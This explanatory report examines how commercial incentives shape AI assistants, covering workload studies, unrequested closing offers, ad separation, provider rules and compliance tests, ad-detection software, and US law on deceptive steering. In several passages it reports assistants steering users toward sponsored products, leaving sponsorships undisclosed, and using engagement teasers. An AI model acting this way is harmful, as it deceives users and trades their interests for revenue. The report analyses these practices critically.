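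ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees' computers, has published several analyses that are hard to reconcile. One compared 10,584 people 180 days before and after they adopted AI, and found that time on email rose by 104 percent and time on messaging by 145 percent (Burleigh, 2026, *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*). Every category of work that ActivTrak measured grew by at least 27 percent. If those categories made up a whole eight-hour day, the day would now last more than ten hours. Yet ActivTrak also reports that the average workday across all employees shrank by nine minutes.

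ActivTrak's newer analysis, which made headlines in November 2026, found that AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer than non-users. It covered 9,140 office workers, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). AI users' workdays averaged 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 hours for non-users, according to PCWPlus' *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ*. But in another publication, ActivTrak writes that the employees who use AI most deeply have shorter workdays. It gives an average of 7 hours 5 minutes for one group of regular users, which is less than the November figure for non-users.

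Comparing users with non-users can also reverse cause and effect, because people who work long hours have more reason to try AI. Using a survey of Korean workers, *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) found that working ten more hours a week was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of using AI, after allowing for other differences between workers. Motivated workers were also more likely to use it.

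The same survey gives the clearest evidence that assistants don't make people work longer. About 52 percent of the Korean workers used generative AI for their jobs, and Suh and Oh estimate that it reduced working time by 3.8 percent, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. People mostly took the saved time as leisure during the workday, and those who saved more time didn't produce noticeably more. The data are self-reported, but they suggest that workers can keep the time they save, at least while the employer doesn't notice it or doesn't claim it.

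In the United States, by contrast, time diaries link exposure to AI with longer working hours. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a government survey from 2004 to 2023 in which people record what they did on one day. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, an increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week.

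That is a surprisingly large effect for the first year of ChatGPT. The diaries don't record whether anybody used AI, but if we guess that the share of people using ChatGPT at work was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation, and assume that only users worked longer, each user would have had to add 12.5 hours a week (3.75 ÷ 0.30). Non-users may have worked longer too, for instance to keep up, but something other than AI could also have lengthened the week in these occupations after 2022.

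Jiang and colleagues also found that exposure to AI was associated with longer hours over the whole period. Most of that period came before chat assistants existed, so an assistant's proposals can't explain much of the association. The study's evidence suggests that employers are a more likely cause. Hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power and where companies faced strong competition. When the pandemic sent people home in 2020, hours also rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring.

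### What workers report about strain

Timestamps and diaries don't fully show whether the same hours of work have become more tiring. For *Technostress in the Age of AI*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 121 software professionals in 26 countries to describe any experience in which AI had made their job harder or more stressful. Fifty-nine described added or more intense work. Much of it was checking and correcting what the AI had written, which sometimes took longer than doing the task without AI. Thirteen reported no such difficulty, and some of them said AI had made their work easier.

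The question invited complaints, so 59 out of 121 isn't a reliable measure of how many developers feel overworked. The answers are more useful for their detail about causes. One developer wrote that "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster" and that the bosses had assigned more work with less time to do it. Another had taken over data science work after layoffs, which the developer attributed to AI.

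A survey with more neutral questions found less strain among heavy users in some respects. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Fast and Spurious*, surveyed 415 software practitioners and compared frequent users of AI with everyone else:

| Answer | Frequent users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| My workload is manageable | 68.6% | 55.3% |
| I feel exhausted from work | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| I am becoming less interested in work | 46.0% | 59.6% |

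Frequent AI users were more likely than other respondents to call their workload manageable, but they were about as exhausted. AI may have made their workload easier, or people with a manageable workload may have had more time to learn the tools. The survey can't show which, because it took place at one point in time. Among frequent users, 84 percent said that AI hadn't reduced the time they spent on code review, which suggests that the time it saves on writing code doesn't carry over to checking it.

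Polls of office workers in general also give different results. *Your colleagues are saving so much time by using AI* (Royle, 2026) describes a poll that Zoom ran with the polling company Morning Consult. In it, 76 percent of AI users said they saved at least 30 minutes a day, and most stepped away from their desks instead of taking on more tasks. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs, which Hubstaff commissioned in October 2026. Forty-six percent of the AI users said their employer expected them to handle more after they started using AI, but only 26 percent said they had used saved time for extra work. Zoom sells AI tools and Hubstaff sells software for tracking employees, so both have an interest in the results. The two polls are still compatible, because employers can expect more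 work from AI users who don't end up doing more.

### A target of 200 queries a month

Employers can also require staff to use AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese medical-device company that built an internal assistant for about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff. Only 14.8 percent tried it in the first month. From April 2025 the company required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned people who missed the target and fined those who missed it repeatedly about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

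The target led many people to try the assistant, 59 percent by the end of June. It also led to a lot of pointless use. Among people who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. If employees had used it only when it helped them, their totals would have varied much more. Many rushed to reach the target in the last days of the month. The researchers classified 31 percent of the queries as exact repeats, personal or off-task.

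In July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 after employees complained that 200 took too much time. The pile-up of users moved to the new number:

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Active users who exceeded the target by more than a tenth | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated, personal or off-task | 31% | 18% |

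Nineteen branches adopted the lower target at once, others did so later, and 15 still enforced the old one in December. Gong and colleagues compared branches that had switched with branches that hadn't. They estimate that the lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month. The average fell by much less than 100 because many employees had never come near the old target. About 26 of the 29 queries were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by about three, which could be due to chance.

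This is unusually clear evidence of employer pressure, because the assistant didn't change when the target did. Its interface showed employees how many queries they had submitted but not how many they needed. The extra queries therefore came from the rule rather than the assistant's design. Employees of technology companies call running up AI use to look good "tokenmaxxing". Where an employer pays for AI by usage, a target like this brings the provider revenue even if the queries accomplish nothing.

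The company's sales staff also sold 7 percent more per month under the lower target. The time they saved on pointless queries was probably too small to explain the increase. If a pointless query takes one minute, 26 of them take less than half an hour a month, and even someone who dropped 100 would gain less than two hours. Gong and colleagues suggest that the rush at the end of the month may have disrupted sales work, which is plausible but can't be tested with their data. The sales figures come from only eight branches, and the true increase could reasonably be anywhere from about 1 to 13 percent. The study didn't measure working hours.

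### Offers at the end of an answer

None of these studies recorded whether the assistant proposed the extra work. The most obvious way it could do so is by ending an answer with an unsolicited offer, such as the one to make slides for the analyst. Joshi and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end answers this way, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often they do it or how often people accept.

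OpenAI announced in the 16 March 2026 entry of its *Model Release Notes* that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…". The company gives no figures for how common these phrases were before or after the update, and doesn't explain why the model had used them.

The timing is some evidence against a simple advertising motive. OpenAI had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT five weeks earlier, so if it only wanted longer conversations, it had more reason than before to keep the teasers. But it could also have had a commercial reason to remove phrases that annoyed users. An offer that begins with "If you want" isn't necessarily a trick, since someone who asks for a tax deadline may well want help working out what they owe.

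*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examines public collections of conversations with language models, and pairs replies that contained a curious question with similar replies that didn't. Users generally wrote longer messages and explored the subject further after a curious question, though the results varied between collections. This doesn't prove that the question kept people talking, because an interesting conversation could have prompted both the question and the longer messages. A question about the user's subject also differs from an offer to carry out another task.

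A longer conversation may not mean that the user is more engaged. In a pilot study described in *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported that the assistant had failed them in 30 percent of conversations with follow-up messages, compared with 12 percent of those with a single exchange. People often wrote again because the first answer was wrong. A researcher who counted messages could therefore mistake attempts to get a correct answer for a desire to keep chatting.

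Break reminders are meant to get people to pause their work. Joshi and colleagues listed ChatGPT's reminder among their examples of misleading design, but their screenshot doesn't show whether the reminder leads anyone to stop. To find out, researchers would have to show it to some users but not others and compare how soon each group stopped working. They could test the layout in the same way by making the stop button the more prominent one for some users.

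OpenAI openly presents one feature as a way to work longer. Codex, its coding agent, gives subscribers a limited amount of use in each five-hour period. Since November 2025, it has automatically offered to switch people to a smaller model when they reach 90 percent of the limit, which OpenAI says is "to help you work longer without interruptions". The offer appears when some people might otherwise have taken a break. But subscribers pay a flat fee, so charging for extra use can't be the direct motive. OpenAI may want to keep subscribers satisfied, and a programmer in the middle of a task may welcome the offer.

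### Whether longer work brings providers more revenue

None of these studies shows that a provider designed a feature to increase its revenue by making people work longer, or that closing offers lengthen the working day. The closest evidence of a link between revenue and work comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. Its monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold over the same period, so spending per pull request grew more than tenfold.

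The provider earned more as the developers did more. But the company had set a goal of doubling output and placed no limit on AI use, which is enough to explain why spending rose. The records don't show whether the agent suggested any of the extra work or whether developers gave it bigger jobs.

An experiment could isolate the assistant's effect on how much people work. A large employer would randomly assign teams to one of two versions of the same assistant for three months. In one version, a filter would delete any closing sentence that offered a task the user hadn't requested. It would leave the rest of the answer unchanged, including necessary warnings, such as a reminder that a file hasn't been saved. The employer should assign whole teams because when one person makes extra slides, colleagues have more to read.

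Suppose an employee reads 20 such offers a day and accepts one that leads to work he or she wouldn't otherwise have done. If that task takes ten minutes, the offers add ten minutes to the day, unless the employee drops something else. An experiment could detect a difference of that size. Suppose also that average daily working time typically varies by 45 minutes between employees, after allowing for how long each one worked before the trial. By the usual statistical standards, the employer would then need about 320 people in each group, plus some more because people on the same team tend to keep similar hours. These numbers are invented, so a pilot would have to replace them with real ones.

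The researchers should measure working time with short diaries as well as computer records, to avoid the timestamp problem that He and colleagues describe. They would also need a measure of output that more AI use can't inflate, such as sales or ratings by managers who don't know which version a team used. If removing the offers shortened the working day without reducing output, the offers had been creating work of little value. If output also fell, some of the extra work had been useful, and the employees might want the offers back.

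The employer could test its own influence at the same time by promising half the teams in each group that their targets wouldn't rise. If working time fell among those teams, whichever version they used, raised expectations would be part of the reason people work more.

Even a clear effect on hours worked wouldn't establish why the provider included the offers at the end of replies. Providers routinely test different versions of a model on their users, and the records of those tests could show whether a provider kept the offers because users finished their tasks more often, or because users used the assistant more and the provider earned more.

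## Design measures that separate advice from revenue

Outsiders rarely see a provider's internal tests, so they can seldom prove why an assistant gives particular advice. A provider can make its motives matter less by building the assistant so that revenue can't affect the advice, or by giving up the income that creates the conflict of interest.

### From a visible gap to a model that doesn't know who paid

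The simplest measure is to separate advertisements visibly from answers. ChatGPT's standard advertisement appears in its own labelled box, and OpenAI's *Ad policies* allow the company to remove advertisements that imitate ChatGPT's appearance or voice. This separation helps users recognise an advertisement, but it can't correct a biased answer above the box. In the e-book experiment, a persuasive assistant kept most of its influence despite labels. Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI is testing, may also make the separation harder to see because the advertisement leads to its own conversation.

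A provider can go further and run advertising on separate systems, as OpenAI says it does, so that the chat model can't normally see the advertisements. The strictest version is a model that never learns who has paid, either during a conversation or in training. In Qiu and Mei's notation, where *u* is the user's preferences, *q* the question and *s* a score that depends on payment, the recommendation of a product *x* must satisfy

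$$P(x \mid u, q, s) = P(x \mid u, q) \quad \text{for every } s$$

If a shoe company doubles its advertising budget or stops advertising, the assistant should recommend its shoes exactly as often as before. The assistant's operator can still choose which advertisements to show based on the answer.

The e-book experiment suggests that this separation would prevent a lot of steering. People chose sponsored books more than twice as often when the assistant argued for them as when it only listed them first, and a model that doesn't know who the sponsor is can't set out to argue for its products. Customers also wouldn't have to ask for a neutral comparison table, which they would think to do only if they suspected a sponsor.

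In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This offers some reassurance about labelled advertisements, but trust is a poor test of hidden influence, because participants in the experiment by Tang and colleagues found answers with unlabelled advertisements more credible than answers without advertisements.

### One shopping request in a separated system

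Suppose a provider builds a separated system, and the runner with wide feet asks it for shoes. Commercial information could still leak in at several points:

1. The model reads the question along with anything it remembers about the runner. OpenAI states that clicking on an advertisement or hiding it adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. But users can share an advertisement with ChatGPT to ask about it, and the model may refer to that conversation in later chats if the user's settings allow it. An advertiser's claims could reach a later answer this way.
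2. A search tool fetches a list of shoes. If sellers can pay for a better position in the search, the list is biased before the model sees it. Advertisers also give OpenAI product catalogues for OpenAI's carousel advertisements. A provider that used such catalogues for ordinary searches too would have better information about advertisers' shoes than about anyone else's.
3. The model chooses a pair and writes the answer. The system prompt must not mention sponsors.
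4. The advertising system reads the conversation and places an advertisement below the answer. This can't change the answer, which the model has already written.
5. The runner buys something or leaves, and the provider keeps a record.

That record can bias later answers if the provider uses it for training. In an invented case, a model recommends brand A's shoes in 500 answers and brand B's in another 500, and only A advertises. The advertisement contains a link that makes buying easier, so 6 percent of the answers about A lead to a purchase (30 in total), compared with 3 percent for B (15). If the provider treats a purchase as the sign of a good answer and trains its next model on those 45 conversations, two-thirds of the examples will recommend A. The next model will tend to favour A, even though neither shoe is better and nobody gave the model a list of advertisers.

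To prevent this, the provider would have to keep purchases and advertising clicks out of the training data and ignore them when deciding which version of a model to release. This would make the assistant less helpful to users, because sales records contain useful information. If half the buyers with wide feet return a certain shoe, the assistant's advice should take that into account. The provider could use return rates and leave out sales figures, but it would have more returns data for brands that sell more, and advertising increases sales.

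Separation also does nothing about bias from other sources, such as the prominence of famous brands in the model's training text.

### Assistants without advertising

A provider can avoid having to separate advice from ad revenue by refusing advertising, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on answers, and product placements that users didn't ask for.

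Anthropic rejects even clearly separated advertisements because they would still reward the company for keeping people in the product longer, even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on it. ChatGPT's advertisements have already spread from below the answers to image generation, which gives this argument some support, but OpenAI has not withdrawn its promise to keep advertising out of the answers.

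The statement's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is overstated. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it benefits when people upgrade or find Claude hard to give up. It also benefits from longer work when customers pay by usage. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code grew about twentyfold without any advertisements.

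Anthropic's statement also doesn't rule out taking a commission on purchases made through Claude. The company plans to let Claude handle purchases from start to finish, as long as the user, not an advertiser, starts the process. But if a runner asked Claude to buy shoes, a commission would still give Anthropic a reason to favour one shop. Anthropic could also change the policy, though it says it would explain its reasons if it needed to do so.

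The main argument against refusing advertising is that it can fund access for people who can't pay. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that advertisements let more people use the company's tools with fewer limits or without paying. Its low-cost Go plan, which also carries advertisements, costs 8 dollars a month in the United States. For a person who can't afford that, an advertisement below a good answer may be better than no answer.

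Advertising can in principle widen access to AI assistants, as it does in the economic model by Ji and colleagues. But Anthropic offers a free plan, which payments from its large business customers can help to fund. It also gives nonprofits a discount and may consider cheaper plans and regional prices.

It is unclear how much access the advertising pays for. OpenAI reportedly earns less than a dollar a year from advertising for each weekly user, which in total equals the revenue from about 10 million Go subscriptions at the American price. Its announcements don't give the cost of serving a free user, so readers can't tell whether a dollar covers most of that cost or very little of it. Anthropic concedes that other companies might reasonably reach a different conclusion about advertising.

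### Written rules for the model

Providers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from most to least authoritative: the company's fixed rules, its system messages, instructions from businesses that pay to use the model, requests from users, and adjustable defaults.

One of the fixed rules forbids the assistant from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI or any other language model provider. OpenAI gives the example of a user on the free plan who needs quick coding hints and is short of money. The assistant should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough. Replying "You should definitely upgrade!" would break the rule.

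OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The company makes a stricter promise in its advertising principles, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT at all. Under the looser wording, OpenAI could count a long conversation as beneficial because the user kept replying.

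Since October 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a rule, under the heading "Respect real-world ties", that discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity.

These rules restrain OpenAI much more than a shop that uses its model. In another of OpenAI's examples, a store called Acme instructs the assistant not to mention other stores and to steer customers back to Acme's products. When a customer asks about a competitor's product, the correct response in the example is to offer Acme's instead. The ban on upselling doesn't apply because the money goes to Acme, not to a provider of language models. Customers may expect this from a shop's own chatbot but not from a travel site that appears to compare all airlines.

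The rules also cover only the model, not the rest of the product. When a free ChatGPT user reaches the message limit, OpenAI can display a banner suggesting that they upgrade or turn advertisements back on. This doesn't break the rules because the banner is part of the interface.

Anthropic trains Claude using a comparable document, Claude's constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection, as when a person wants working code and doesn't want to learn programming. Claude should also not value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake. Business customers may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. It is debatable whether a needlessly expensive flight harms a "basic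 interest".

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well models follow OpenAI's rules overall. They wrote 596 short test conversations covering 225 specific points in the rules. Another OpenAI model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

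Those figures are weak evidence about commercial behaviour. Guo and Wolfe, who work at OpenAI, report results for whole sections of the Model Spec, with no separate figure for the rule against upselling. They used 596 conversations to test 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. A model that broke a rule half the time would still pass all three tests about one time in eight. The conversations also imitate simple everyday use, whereas a sales instruction from a business would put much more pressure on the model.

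An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), covered 16 models from six companies, again using language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Claude's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent. The companies' rules differ, so the scores don't show which model treats users better.

The tests by Wu and colleagues come closer to the question, although the researchers didn't set out to check either company's rules. Claude 4.5 Opus, which predates the current constitution, seldom recommended the overpriced flight but hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. One overall compliance score would hide that difference. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that companies should report how far their models follow the published rules and how they ensure this. For commercial nudges, a useful report would give separate results for upselling, undisclosed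 sponsorship and encouragement to keep chatting.

### Software that detects advertisements in an answer

Users could also run their own software to look for advertisements blended into a model's answer. Ordinary ad blockers often recognise an advertisement by the web address it comes from. That fails when the advertisement is a sentence in the answer, so the software has to judge the wording.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how well this works. They trained detectors on real answers from four AI search products, including Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. Language models had inserted advertisements into many of these answers. Heineking and colleagues then imitated advertisers who try to avoid detection, by using newer models to write the advertisements and by changing the style. An advertisement could be obvious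 or subtle, and it could appeal to emotions or give factual reasons. Subtle, factual advertisements from newer models were the hardest for most detectors:

| Detector | What it examines | Familiar advertisements found | Subtle, factual ones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Each word fragment in the context of the whole answer | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM | Whether neighbouring sentences belong together | 93.8% | 62.7% |
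| Random forest | Which words each sentence contains | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector performed almost as well after the change in style, but a phone may not be powerful enough to run it. The random forest can run on almost any device, but it missed more than half of the subtle advertisements.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in daily use than in the test, where nearly a third of the answers contained an advertisement. The published figures imply that the random forest wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the clean answers and ModernBERT about 0.2 percent. If only one answer in 100 contained a hidden advertisement, fewer than one in five of ModernBERT's alarms would be false, but about six in seven of the random forest's would be, and people would soon ignore them.

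A blocker also has to remove the advertisement without damaging the answer. In subtle, factual advertisements from newer models, ModernBERT marked the exact words of only 69 percent of the target elements, such as the product's name or the surrounding sales pitch. A blocker that relied on it would often delete too much or leave part of the advertisement behind.

These results also come only from tests in which a model added an advertisement to a finished answer. Heineking and colleagues did not test answers in which payment had influenced the wording throughout, as some of the proposed auctions would allow. Such answers might contain no separate passage to find.

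Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, tried to detect sales talk across a whole conversation. They used 630 artificial conversations, a third with recommendations the user had asked for, a third with unrequested ones and a third with none. Given one example of each kind, GPT-4 classified 86.4 percent correctly. A model of about 400 megabytes, small enough to run on a user's own device, classified 78.6 percent correctly. The small model may still be better for private conversations, because using GPT-4 means sending the conversation to another company.

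Sorting conversations this way could catch an assistant that starts promoting headphones to someone who wants help with an essay. It wouldn't help the runner, who asked for a recommendation, because a steered answer and an honest one would both count as requested.

An ad detector recognises promotional language but can't identify who paid for it. It would also miss an assistant that favours a sponsor by raising doubts about every other product. Advertisers could run the same detector on their own drafts and keep only the ones it doesn't flag.

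### Collecting less personal information

A provider can reduce how much personal information an assistant draws out of users by instructing it to ask only for facts that would change its advice, and to explain why it needs them. The experiment by Zhan and colleagues suggests that instructions greatly affect how much a chatbot collects. But an assistant that is too reluctant to ask may miss something important, such as an illness that makes a medicine unsafe.

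The same principle applies when an agent passes information to other companies. In an example from OpenAI, a user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and a web page offers an instant check if the agent puts the user's Social Security number and income into a link. The agent should look for a more trustworthy source, because opening that link could expose the number.

Short retention periods limit what a provider can do with facts it already has. If the provider deletes the runner's remark about a marathon after a month, it can't use the remark to choose advertisements a year later. But the assistant will have to ask again if the runner returns, and deleting the remark can't remove what a model has already learned from the conversation in training.

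ChatGPT lets users clear their advertising data, which OpenAI then removes from its servers within 30 days. This deletes the record of advertisements and the list of topics but not the chats, which can still influence advertisements if the user leaves personalisation on and allows the use of past chats. A Temporary Chat is more thorough because it shows no advertisements and neither uses memory nor adds to it. But users have to choose it before starting the conversation, and they don't always know in advance that they will mention something private.

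With local processing, the provider might never receive the runner's foot width. It could send the runner's phone a list of 200 shoes with their measurements, and a small model on the phone could pick the ones that fit. The provider wouldn't learn the width unless the runner then opened five pages of extra-wide shoes on its site. The runner would probably get somewhat worse advice, because a phone can't run the largest models. The provider would lose data it could use for advertising, so it has little reason to offer the option unless customers pay for privacy.

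### Stopping points and suggestions at work

The measures described so far do little about work intensification, because an assistant can create extra work without recommending a product or learning anything private. A stopping point lets users decide in advance when to stop working, whereas a break reminder interrupts them when they are already absorbed in a task.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules of this kind for agents. The user and the agent should agree on what the agent may do, how much time and money it may spend, and when it must ask for approval. Every agreement must include a time after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new agreement. These rules address the problem of an agent that runs all night under metered pricing and produces ten versions of a report when one would have been enough.

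The agent can still influence the budget. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London without giving a budget, and the agent suggests a limit of $4,000. The user can object, but many people accept the first number they see. The agent may also ask for a larger budget when this would substantially improve the result, and an agent that profited from extra use would tend to report that it would. If the agent asks too often, users get into the habit of approving everything, a risk OpenAI acknowledges.

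Limiting how long the agent works doesn't limit how long the user works. The analyst who asked for a summary of sales figures may get it in two minutes and then spend the evening on slides. A setting that stops the assistant from offering further tasks at the end of an answer would be more useful to her, and she could still ask for slides.

No published study appears to have tested such a setting. If a workplace trial found that the offers mostly create unnecessary work, a provider or employer should switch them off by default. The provider would lose some income from usage fees, but an employer that pays by usage would save money, so it has a reason to ask for the setting.

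## Law, duties of loyalty and outside audits

A provider can drop a design measure unless the law requires it. Most laws that apply to commercial nudges are older than AI assistants. Lawmakers wrote them for sellers, advertisers and data collectors, and it isn't always clear how they apply to an assistant's answers.

### Deception and unfairness in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive, and the FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

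Under the separate test for unfairness, a practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Small losses to a large number of people can count as substantial injury.

Suppose the runner with wide feet asks for the best shoes at about 100 dollars, and the assistant recommends the 140-dollar pair because of an undisclosed commission. This is probably deceptive, because a reasonable person would take the recommendation as the assistant's honest choice and would probably trust it less if they knew about the payment. The FTC has long told people who endorse products for money to disclose the connection when their audience wouldn't expect it. The case would be weaker against a shoe shop's own chatbot, because customers expect a shop to promote its stock. Hiding the commission may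 also be unfair, because customers can't avoid a commission they don't know about. The runner pays only 50 dollars more than for the cheaper pair, but a large provider could repeat the sale a million times.

The assistant could instead clearly label the pair as sponsored, then argue for it and raise doubts about every alternative. If the doubts are truthful, deception is much harder to prove because the label discloses the sponsorship. The FTC judges the overall impression, so it could argue that people still mistook a sales pitch for neutral advice. The e-book experiment gives this argument some support, since most people reported no bias despite the labels, though they may have known about the sponsorship. Unfairness is no easier to prove, because a warned customer can ask elsewhere. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* describes a dissent in which the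 FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, insisted on proof of substantial, unavoidable injury.

Section 5 therefore deals with hidden payments much better than with open persuasion. But in the e-book experiment, more people chose a sponsored book when the persuasion was labelled than when it was concealed.

A company's own promises can also make it liable. As long as OpenAI publishes its promise of answer independence, breaking it would be a fairly ordinary case of deception, like the many cases the FTC has brought over broken privacy promises. *Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026) is partly right to call the promise "a marketing pitch, not an obligation", because OpenAI could withdraw it for future answers and the FTC would need evidence of a breach.

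### The FTC's companion inquiry and its statement on steering

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character Technologies, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It used a power that lets it study an industry without pursuing a particular violation. The announcement focused on children and teenagers, but the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines a companion product broadly enough to include ChatGPT as well as Replika. The definition covers generative AI that can simulate human-like communication, for example by offering professional advice or entertainment.

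Several of the questions require each company to explain how its product earns money and to disclose any connection it has drawn between revenue and measures of use. Each company must also describe features designed to make conversations longer or more frequent, and show what it tells users about paid recommendations. A company official has to swear to the answers. The FTC doesn't appear to have published any findings, and it generally has to report confidential business information in aggregate or anonymous form.

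The FTC has since opened a further investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers. A spokesperson confirmed the investigation but gave no details, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*, so it may not concern commercial influence.

The FTC came closer to addressing steering in July 2026, with its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output contrary to their reasonable expectations. It quotes AI companies' own marketing as evidence of those expectations, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that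 a company could avoid deception by disclosing its other aims repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously.

The FTC's proposal is about undisclosed ideological aims, not commissions. But if a hidden political objective makes an answer deceptive, a hidden sponsor presumably does too. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted a final version.

Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The objection is much weaker against a rule on paid recommendations, because the FTC would have to prove that payment changed the answer, not which product is best. American courts also give commercial speech less protection than political speech, and they give misleading commercial speech none.

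### State laws

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots (HB 452) has some of the strictest advertising rules for any chatbot. If the chatbot advertises a product in a conversation, it must clearly identify the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship. The company also may not use what the user writes to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when it advertises the chatbot itself. For example, a user's mention of insomnia shouldn't trigger an advertisement for sleeping pills. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 per violation.

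This rule bans ChatGPT's usual method of choosing advertisements, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy or that a reasonable person would believe can help manage a mental health condition. Some people use general assistants that way, so which products the law covers is open to dispute.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI system if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An early version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed that restriction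 before passing the bill.

SB 243 lets an injured person sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*), but it doesn't regulate advertising or commissions. An older California law, from 2018, bans deceiving people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. That is little help to someone who knows ChatGPT is a machine but doesn't know who is paying the company that runs it.

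More state laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states, and its categories include limits on advertising, limits on designs that increase engagement, and independent audits. The bills' effect will depend heavily on their definitions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get some of their main products exempted.

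### Bills in Congress

Most of the federal bills protect only minors. The Youth AI Privacy Act, introduced in the Senate in March 2026, would ban chatbot advertisements to minors and features that encourage minors to spend more time with chatbots, according to the Office of Sen. Edward Markey. The Addictive Design Act, introduced in July, would keep minors away from chatbots that, for example, require payment or further engagement to continue a conversation (IANS, *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots*, 2026). ChatGPT's advertising programme began with adults only, so neither bill would affect most of it.

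The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a bill Representative Seth Magaziner introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in August, would apply to companies whose assistants or AI search summaries have more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose to all users when a commercial arrangement causes the assistant to mention a product, change a ranking or omit a competitor, even if the user hadn't asked for a recommendation.

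The disclosure would have to appear with or before the answer, state the type of relationship and remain attached if the user saved or shared the conversation. Each company would keep an up-to-date internal register of its arrangements. Users could ask whether payment had influenced any answer they received, and the company couldn't instruct the assistant to deny it.

An injured user could recover actual losses or up to 1,000 dollars per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could triple the award for deliberate violations. In the e-book experiment, concealed persuasion would have earned about 18 cents per user at a commission of one dollar, so awards of 1,000 dollars to one user in about 5,500 would cancel the gain. But few users would suspect anything, and the company would own the register that could prove their case.

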